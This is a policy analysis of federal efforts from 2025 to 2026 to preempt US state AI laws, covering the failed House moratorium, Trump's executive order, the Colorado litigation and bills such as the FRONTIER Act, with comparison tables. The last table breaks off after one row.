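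A model trained in a data center can cause harm anywhere. In January 2026, users of Grok made sexualized images of real people, including children, and posted them on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. A Shelby County air permit does not cover what images Grok produces. Refusing to permit xAI's turbines would not have protected the people in the images, because xAI could have trained the model in another state.

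A safe model can be trained in a data center that pollutes its neighborhood, and a dangerous one in a data center that doesn't, so rules on one risk are a poor substitute for rules on the other. State legislators have concentrated on the buildings. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that concern about AI itself motivates some activists but is almost absent from state data-center bills. Of the 47 data-center measures that states had enacted by the end of July, 16 imposed new rules and nine cut incentives.

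Right-to-compute laws restrict the state as well as local governments. A Montana rule requiring developers to test large models before release would have to meet the same legal standard as a county's limit on a data center. The compelling interest in deepfakes covers people who knowingly distribute them, but does not clearly cover the company whose model produces them. The state could argue that its interest in prevention is also compelling, but it would have to prove that.

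Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centers that would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI safety laws and labor protections. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid than a local one because companies could not move to the next county. But they could still train models in existing data centers or build new ones abroad.

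## The 2025 House proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation

A month after Montana passed its Right to Compute Act, the U.S. House of Representatives voted to stop states and cities from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. The ban was section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, so it never took effect. It is still the clearest example of asymmetric preemption for AI, because its list of state laws that would survive began with those that help AI companies.

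### What the House passed

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the proposed ban on May 11, 2025, and the committee approved it 29 to 24 that week, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The section that would have stopped states from restricting AI would also have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, largely with commercial AI.

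The original text in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) barred states from enforcing any law "regulating" AI. Before the full House voted on May 22, Republicans changed this to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and added an exception for criminal penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print* marks these edits, which narrowed the ban only slightly because companies sell nearly all commercial AI across state lines. The bill passed 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later admitted she had not known about the AI ban and said it would have been a reason to vote no.

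The ban applied to enforcement, so states could still have passed AI laws but could not have enforced new or existing ones until 2035. It also covered "automated decision systems", meaning any process based on statistics, data analytics or machine learning that produces a score or recommendation to influence a human decision, which would include credit scoring. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the same definition in a memo on the Senate's version (*Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*) to warn that states could lose oversight of insurance algorithms, self-driving cars and models for setting utility rates.

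The House then listed what states could still enforce:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal impediments to AI or to facilitate its deployment or operation
- laws whose primary purpose and effect was to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement or reporting in a way that helped people adopt AI
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation, liability or taxes, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way
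- fees and bonds that were reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems
- any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty

The exceptions to the ban were poorly drafted. The House joined the conditions about a law's purpose, requirements and fees with "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. A general consumer protection law would fail because its primary purpose is not to promote AI. The R Street Institute, which supported the ban, treated the conditions as separate exceptions. The House probably meant this, because otherwise the exception for general laws would protect almost none of them. The Senate's last version put "or" between the purpose and requirements conditions.

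Under the criminal exception, a state could have kept an AI rule by making violations a crime. The ban would have voided a civil fine for failing to publish a safety plan but allowed a jail term for the same failure. By May 2025, half the states had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a count by the watchdog group Public Citizen reported in Fortune (2025). Whether each law survived would have depended heavily on whether its penalties were civil or criminal.

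The House proposal set no federal standard to replace the state rules it would have displaced. Ordinary lawsuits would probably have continued, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that similar words in a boat safety law did not block claims under judge-made common law. But a state could not have enforced a new statute making AI developers liable, though it could have enforced one shielding them from lawsuits, which would have fit the first exception.

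### Six state laws under the ban

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the AI also had to assess its effects and notify the people affected. The ban would have suspended these duties, which apply only to AI and carry civil penalties. A rejected applicant could still have sued under Colorado's general civil rights laws, but companies would not have had to do the assessments that might reveal the discrimination.

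*California's SB 53.* Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after the ban had failed. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The ban would have made both duties unenforceable. California could not easily have saved them with a technology-neutral law, because no ordinary software is comparable to a frontier model. It is less clear whether the ban would have blocked SB 53's protection of employees who report dangers. A court might call that labor law, but it applies only to frontier developers. The ban would not have blocked the act's plan for a public computing cluster to help researchers and startups build AI.

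Utah's AI statute requires some businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI, and it provides for a regulatory sandbox. The ban would have suspended the disclosure duty and probably spared the sandbox, as MultiState concluded. A company might have argued, however, that the disclosure duty disqualified the entire statute from the exception for helpful laws, because that exception refers to a whole "law or regulation", while the criminal exception refers to "any provision" of one. Courts usually judge one provision at a time and would probably have rejected this argument. The conditions in Utah's sandbox agreements raise a second doubt, since the R Street Institute thought it unclear whether the ban would reach voluntary programs.

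Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas AI act in June 2025, while the Senate was debating the ban. The act forbids developing AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully, and it also creates a sandbox. Government Technology reported in May that the House text would make the act impossible to enforce. That is true of the prohibitions, which carry civil penalties, but not of the sandbox. The act also bars state agencies from using AI to give people social scores. This part would probably have survived as a proprietary decision, because it limits the state's own agencies rather than private companies. Texas also bars its cities from regulating AI, so under the House bill the state would have had little power over AI and its cities none.

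A data-center tax exemption would easily have survived the ban. It hardly regulates AI, and even if a court thought otherwise, it facilitates deployment, which the ban allowed. Virginia's tax on data centers' electricity is a harder case, because the ban's definition of an AI system included hardware that operates partly by using AI, and the House listed taxes among the forbidden requirements. Virginia could have argued that it taxes every large data center, whatever the computers are doing.

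A company that cheated customers through a chatbot would still have broken a state's general fraud law, and a prosecutor could also have relied on the ban's criminal exception. But if an attorney general had issued rules under that law requiring companies to test chatbots for deception, a company could have objected that the state had turned a general law into an AI law.

The R Street Institute told states that they could avoid such problems by drafting neutral laws. For lending, it suggested stronger rules against discrimination by all automated decision systems. But the ban covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so it might have blocked the suggested law too. To be safe, a state would have had to write a rule for every lending decision, including those people make without software.

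### The case for the ban

Supporters objected most to a patchwork of state rules. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, warned that more than 1,000 state bills would overwhelm American developers and help China. That number overstates the problem, because most bills never pass. After the ban failed, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force. These laws can still be a burden if they conflict, but many cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes.

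Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that without the ban "the people we are hurting the worst are the entrepreneurs", according to S&P Global. This is a reasonable worry about Colorado's act, which covered ordinary employers and lenders, although it exempted some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from part of the paperwork. But it is a poor argument against laws on frontier models. The R Street Institute's main example, a New York bill to require safety reports and outside audits, applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

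Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, backed the ban despite having signed the Colorado act, because he wanted to give Congress time to write a national law. Ten years without state rules would have made such a law less likely, because AI companies would have had more reason to accept a federal standard if the alternative was fifty state ones. Similarly, Minnesota legislators set minimum pay for Uber drivers after Minneapolis had passed its own. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, complained that Congress was unable to regulate AI itself but able to stop others from doing so.

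### Why bar only the strict laws?

If companies need the same rules everywhere, permissive state laws should be a problem too. Under the House bill, every state could have had its own sandbox application and terms, shield against lawsuits and fast-track permits. A company working in twenty states might have had to study twenty sets of privileges. Congress could have voided state AI laws of every kind, as Florida does with local gun ordinances, but the House bill protected some of them.

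Supporters can reasonably reply that only a state's restrictions burden people in other states. A company can ignore a Utah sandbox or a Virginia tax break, but it must obey a California rule to sell in California. Developers usually release one model for the whole country, so they may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. People in Ohio would then pay more for a product, or wait longer for it, because of legislators they did not elect. A ban on restrictions alone would remove this burden.

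The reply does not justify this ban, though it explains why Congress might worry more about a strict state than a generous one. Permissive laws can also harm outsiders, since a model developed under one state's weak rules can hurt people in all the others. The ban would have left those other states unable to protect themselves. It also covered rules that mostly affect people within the state that passes them. A Utah business that tells its customers they are talking to a chatbot does not delay anything in Ohio, and national lenders already follow lending laws that vary by state.

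The reply also supports a national standard better than it supports having none. The R Street Institute pointed to airlines, trucking and medicines as markets where Congress displaced state rules. But the federal government certifies aircraft and approves drugs, and states kept their power over truck safety when Congress stopped them from regulating truckers' prices and routes. The Institute's closest precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state taxes on internet access and electronic commerce without adding federal ones. Unlike a missing tax, which costs a state revenue, a missing incident report can leave it unaware that a product is dangerous.

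The remaining argument is that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products are enough, and that faster deployment is worth the risk they leave. This argument is serious but has little to do with uniformity. It depends on how much harm general laws can prevent, and most of them work only after someone is hurt and can identify the cause.

### Constitutional doubts

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) collected warnings from lawyers who expected states to argue that the ban violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to Congress. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argued that the ban strained the limits of preemption because it displaced state laws "regardless of alignment or aim", whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule. The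 claim about aim is mistaken, because the House proposal spared some laws and suspended others according to their aim.

The ban's order that no state "may enforce" certain laws resembles the commandeering that *Murphy* forbids. But a court could have read it like the Airline Deregulation Act, as giving companies a right to be free of state rules. The reference to interstate commerce would have helped, since it tied the ban to one of Congress's powers. The ban was weakest where no private company was involved, as with Texas's limits on its own agencies.

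### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The Senate's Byrd Rule excludes from such bills any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim, and a flat ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. On June 5, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released a version that tied the ban to federal funding, according to Roll Call (2025). States could seek a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI rules for ten years. The money would come through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for bringing internet service to places that lack it.

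The asymmetry was now a funding condition, under which the federal government would pay states to build AI infrastructure if they did not regulate AI. Cruz called it voluntary, and many states would have refused because the new money, after a $25 million set-aside, averaged less than $10 million per state.

Cantwell argued that the condition would apply to the whole $42.45 billion because the June 25 draft blocked spending under "this section", which she took to mean the entire broadband program. The draft also required every state to certify that it was complying with the pause. Utah had not yet passed its $317 million allocation on to internet providers, so in Cantwell's reading it would have had to choose between that money and its AI disclosure law. The Center for American Progress (2025) reached a similar conclusion, noting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran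 the program, had praised the bill for ending "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program could not do. Lutnick also credited the bill with creating a national standard, but it contained none.

The difference also matters constitutionally. A state can easily decline $10 million, but if refusing meant losing hundreds of millions that Congress had already promised for another purpose, the state could argue under *NFIB v. Sebelius* that it had no real choice.

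Senate Republicans rewrote the text on June 27 to fix most of this problem, after the Senate parliamentarian reportedly advised that the draft might break the rules. The final text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, applied the pause only to states that took some of the new $500 million. But it appears to have let the Commerce Department withdraw any broadband grant from a state that took the money and then broke the pause. A state that accepted $10 million might have put its whole allocation at risk.

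Companies might also have been able to sue to enforce the pause. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought they probably could have, because the text itself barred participating states from enforcing AI rules and did not leave the matter to the Commerce Department.

### The 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years. They also named laws on child online safety and on rights to a person's voice and likeness as examples of general laws that states could keep enforcing, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

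Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the compromise's condition that exempted laws not burden AI disproportionately would probably have defeated the purpose of the deal. The ELVIS Act, for example, falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* presented the new list of exempted laws as a clarification of an existing exception. But the earlier exception required only that a law treat AI like comparable systems. Under the compromise, a privacy law that treated everyone alike might have failed because AI companies use more data and would find it harder to obey.

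Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the provision, because even Cruz voted for the amendment after the compromise collapsed.

Opposition was still broad. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had objected, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. In a letter, 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent opposed the House version. Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states, Insurance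 Journal (2025) reported. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of their competitor Anthropic, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard.

State officials wanted to keep their own power, which probably explains much of the agreement between the parties. Senators depend on the same voters as governors do, and several had been state officials themselves. Cities have rarely had such allies when a state took away their power to regulate guns or ride-hailing.

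Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee where the ban began, promised to keep working on it. "Hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end," Guthrie said, according to Inside Privacy.

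## The December 2025 executive order and the federal bills of 2026

In the fall of 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that pursued the same goal without a vote in Congress.

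A president cannot void a state law by executive order unless the Constitution or a statute gives him that authority. Trump therefore told federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, withhold money from states, look for authority to preempt state laws in existing statutes, and write a bill for Congress.

### Pressure without a statute

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal rules preempt it. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Preemption is not much easier to prove, because the federal government has few rules on AI.

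The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The department could also name state laws that promote AI. The order, like the 2025 House bill, therefore sorts state laws by whether they restrict or help AI companies.

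As far as federal law allows, the order makes states with listed laws ineligible for leftover money from the broadband program that Senator Cruz had tried to use in 2025. Roughly half the program's money was going to be left over after construction because the Commerce Department had pushed states toward cheaper technology. The order also requires other agencies to consider whether to give grants only to states that have no such laws or promise not to enforce them while the grant lasts.

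The legal basis for the broadband condition is weak. Congress created the program in 2021 without any condition on AI laws, and an agency needs authority from Congress to add one. The Senate removed Cruz's proposal, which would have supplied some of that authority.

The order also gave tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, had to explain when that ban preempts state laws on AI outputs. The theory is that a state law forces a company to deceive its customers if it requires the company to change a model's accurate answers, for instance to avoid a discriminatory result. But an FTC policy statement does not bind courts, and states have long had their own consumer protection laws alongside the federal one.

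The order required the FCC to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This was the only part of the order that could have produced a substitute standard without Congress. Such a standard would probably exceed the FCC's power, since the agency regulates communications networks. In 2019 a federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state rules for internet service after giving up its own authority to regulate that service.

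### The exceptions in section 8

Section 8 of the order required two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a national AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", or on a state government's purchase and use of AI. The infrastructure exception did not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the advisers could still propose overriding state permitting rules that cover construction generally.

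If Congress enacted these exceptions, they would form a savings clause. The exception for state purchasing is the proprietary exception that let Arlington set a speed limit for its vans. The exception for data centers would let a county keep regulating a site's noise and water use. States would keep power over data centers and their own contracts, but outside child safety they would have little power over AI models.

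The exceptions in section 8 limit only what the advisers could recommend. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. A state that relied on section 8 as if it were a statute would be taking a risk.

The White House sent its recommendation to Congress in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House urged Congress to preempt state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning power over AI infrastructure, and control over their own use of AI. They could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It also advised Congress against creating a new federal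 body to regulate AI.

This argument, like the similar one for the 2025 House ban, supports a federal rule better than it supports having no rule, and the March recommendation offered little in the way of a federal rule.

### The Colorado case

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In its first court case against a state AI law, the task force joined a lawsuit that xAI had filed in April to block Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. xAI argued that the Act's duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change what Grok says, in violation of the First Amendment.

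The Justice Department joined the case later that month with a different claim. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination from its definition of discrimination. This claim did not concern a patchwork of state laws, and the department could not use it against a law like California's SB 53, which has no such exemption.

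In May, before any court had ruled on these claims, Colorado's legislators replaced the act with a milder law, SB 189. The new law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system helps decide something important, such as a job or loan application, and explain any refusal.

The lawsuit probably hurried the repeal more than it caused it. Governor Polis had asked for changes to the act when he signed it in 2024, and in August 2025, four months before Trump's order, legislators postponed its start because they could not agree on a revision. But the threat of a federal lawsuit gave the act's opponents another argument in the negotiations.

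The order's other provisions had less effect. The Commerce Department missed the March deadline for its list, which delayed the broadband penalty and the FCC proceeding because both depended on it. States meanwhile kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois adopted its own frontier-model law in 2026, which also requires outside audits. The order may have discouraged legislators from introducing other bills, but nobody has counted such cases.

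### The June draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better at hacking than earlier ones, and the White House became more worried about the risks of AI. Trump signed an order asking some developers to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026). Congress had not designed this power for AI models, and Anthropic had no hearing.

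Eight days earlier, Roll Call had reported on a bipartisan draft bill that would give the federal government powers written for the purpose. Representative Obernolte, who had argued for the 2025 ban, sponsored it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Licensed outside auditors would have checked whether the plans were adequate. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have written the detailed rules, with $100 million a year to spend.

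In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have enforced general laws and, as The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reported, laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

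The draft would have displaced state rules on many more models than the federal rules covered. The federal duties applied only to frontier models, but the draft defined an AI model as any set of values that a machine-learning process has calculated to turn input data into predictions. This would include a small program that scores rental applications, so the draft would have displaced state rules on how companies train such programs without replacing them with federal ones.

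### Bullock's objection and the sponsors' reply

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI but opposed it as written because it would broadly preempt state laws on AI development. Bullock thought federal agencies could write and enforce audit rules that no state could match.

Bullock's argument depends on how judges would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. It is narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law with a connection to the subject. But it seems broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of a 2003 federal law on commercial email, which preempts only state laws whose text names the forbidden subject. Bullock expected courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned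 the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court struck down the sales ban because, in effect, it regulated their operations.

The draft's definition of "development" included training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. A court might treat a state law on chatbots for children as a rule on development if a company could obey it only by retraining the model, even though the law might appear to regulate the companies that offer the chatbots. Bullock thought Idaho's law on conversational AI might be preempted for this reason.

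Bullock considered several other laws almost certain to fall:

- the Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material
- California's AB 2013, which makes developers describe their training data
- California privacy rules on automated decisions
- Colorado's SB 189

Colorado would thus have lost even the milder law that it had passed while the federal government was suing over the old one.

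The prediction about courts is uncertain. Bullock's precedents concern statutes with broader wording, and the exception for activities after deployment would have given states a good defense. But the uncertainty would still have burdened states, because any company could have challenged a child-safety law and forced the state to argue over an untested phrase.

Bullock was more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. The existing California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models were meant as a start, and states have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has. If models became more dangerous, Congress might fail to strengthen the federal rules while states could not act.

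The three-year limit partly addresses this worry, but Congress can extend such limits. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which the R Street Institute cited as a precedent for the 2025 ban, began as a three-year moratorium. Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Bullock also said it would be acceptable for Congress to preempt state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks if it replaced them with stronger federal rules on the same subjects.

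The sponsors largely accepted this. On June 9 Trahan expressed cautious optimism about the draft, and Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) described the framework as open to revision. After seven weeks of comments, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a new bill that limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues covered by the federal rules. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, backed the new bill, and Trahan's office cited its support in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

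### The FRONTIER Act

The new bill, introduced on July 23, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its substitute standard is the most detailed of any AI preemption bill so far, and its duties increase with a company's size:

- Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and must report serious safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.
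- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with a yearly outside audit.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verification organization with continuing access to its records.

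Breaking these rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which in most cases means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An emergency order would initially last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this process. That limit appears to be a response to the export controls on Fable 5.

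The preemption clause in section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States would keep their general laws, rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on the state's own AI systems. Colorado's SB 189 would probably survive, because it concerns decisions such as hiring and lending.

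Trahan's office named the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. But the word "new" could let California argue that SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes no new obligation. The sponsors plainly meant to include that law, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give their summary.

The clause is asymmetric because it bars only obligations. Without needing an exception, a state may still subsidize developers, suspend rules for them in a sandbox or build them a public computing cluster. Unlike the 2025 House bill, however, the FRONTIER Act sets federal rules in place of those it displaces and gives states a role in enforcement. A state attorney general may choose to receive the federal reports and may sue companies that break the transparency and audit rules, whereas Texas cities have no comparable rights over self-driving cars.

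States would also keep some power that the sponsors did not advertise. Because the three barred areas all concern information, a state could apparently still forbid the release of a model that its developer knows could help build a biological weapon, or make the developer pay for the resulting harm. But it could not require the developer to get outside certification first or to send the state its test results. To enforce its strictest rules, a state would therefore have to rely on information from the federal government or from lawsuits after the harm.

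The federal rules closely but imperfectly match the ones they displace. For disclosure and audits, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state could probably still require reports about smaller models. This gap may matter more as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, because the under secretary can raise the 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it.

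The clause on incident reports has no such limit. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", while the federal duty covers only serious incidents with frontier models. Read literally, the clause could stop a state from requiring the maker of a smaller model to report that the model's safeguards had failed. Waymo, which builds AI models, might argue that the clause also blocks California's rules on reporting failures of its cars. California would probably win by answering that its rules concern the use of cars on roads, which states may still regulate.

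A gap in timing is more serious. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish their risk plans. During that year, a state could be unable to enforce its own requirement even though the federal one had not taken effect. The sponsors could fix this by making preemption start when the federal duties do.

When the sponsors narrowed the clause, they also dropped the June draft's end date, so states would lose less power, but permanently. This seems a good trade for states if the federal agency does its job. If it doesn't, a state would have to persuade Congress to change the law, as would towns that doubt the FCC's 1996 exposure limits.

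Critics also wanted protection for employees who report dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had a whistleblower section, which Bullock found weak. SB 53's employee protections would probably survive, since section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not their staff.

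In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### From a ceiling to a floor

In September, senators were working on a stronger substitute that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. A duty of care normally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, which goes further than publishing a plan. Whether that would justify the loss of state laws depends on how many the final text overrode and on who could sue a careless company.

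On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) instead proposed a federal floor, releasing an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states "to set safeguards of their own". The same day, Trahan released a revision that also keeps stronger state rules.

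The case for a floor is stronger for frontier models than the companies' warnings about a patchwork suggest. Bullock notes that the transparency rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws are substantially identical, so a company can meet all three with nearly the same documents. But a floor would not keep them identical. Illinois already requires audits that California does not, and a state could demand a change to the model itself, which would affect customers everywhere. A narrow ceiling on rules about training, with a floor for everything else, would address that concern better than either the June draft or a pure floor.

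The 2025 House bill would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them. The table shows how the federal proposals changed during 2026.

| Proposal | What states may not do | What they may still promote | Substitute standard | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House recommendation (March) | Regulate AI development or burden AI unduly | Any use or development of AI | A "minimally burdensome" national standard | Unspecified |
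| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | AI use, research and investment | Risk plans, incident reports and audits for frontier developers | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Add duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Anything that adds no such duty | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | No end date |
| Senate draft (September) | Enforce the AI laws it overrides | Subsidies and other spending | A duty of care and federal power to block models | Under negotiation |
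| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Excuse developers from federal duties | Anything, and states may also be stricter | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers | Does not apply |

The SAFE AI Act is the least developed of these. Its sponsors have published an outline and are still asking experts for advice on the text. Many hard questions, such as whether a state rule that conflicts with a federal one is "stronger", depend on wording that does not yet exist.

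### The new Congress

Control in Congress changes in January 2027 because of the November elections. Every bill that Congress has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Republicans will no longer decide alone which AI bills advance, so a ban like the one the House passed by a single vote in 2025 has little chance.

The elections do not settle whether Congress will choose a ceiling or a floor, because neither party is united on it. Trahan, a Democrat, accepted preemption in the June draft to get federal safety rules, and Polis, also a Democrat, supported the 2025 ban. Maloy, a Republican, supports a floor, and many Republican governors and state legislators probably would too. Because of the Senate's 60-vote requirement, a party with a narrow majority also cannot pass either version alone.

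Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. The White House asked Congress in March to preempt state laws, and a floor would not do that. Supporters of a floor may therefore have to offer some preemption to get his signature, while supporters of a ceiling will have to offer Democrats federal rules strong enough to replace the state ones. The FRONTIER Act resembles such a bargain.

The executive order stays in force unless Trump withdraws it or a court blocks it, so the task force can keep suing states while Congress negotiates. State laws remain enforceable unless a court rules otherwise. Colorado's SB 189 takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets.

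## How the cases compare, and what happened to safety capacity

The federal AI proposals differ most in what they would replace state rules with, as do the laws on older technologies. The table compares the cases using the five questions asked earlier about the Texas law on self-driving cars. Where state laws differ, it uses one as an example.

| Case | What lower governments may not do | What they may still do | Substitute standard | Liability | Cost of defiance |
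| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns (Florida) | Pass almost any rule on guns or ammunition | Set rules for their own staff; court gun makers | State gun laws, with gaps | Federal law bars most suits over criminal misuse | Fines for officials; damages up to $100,000 |
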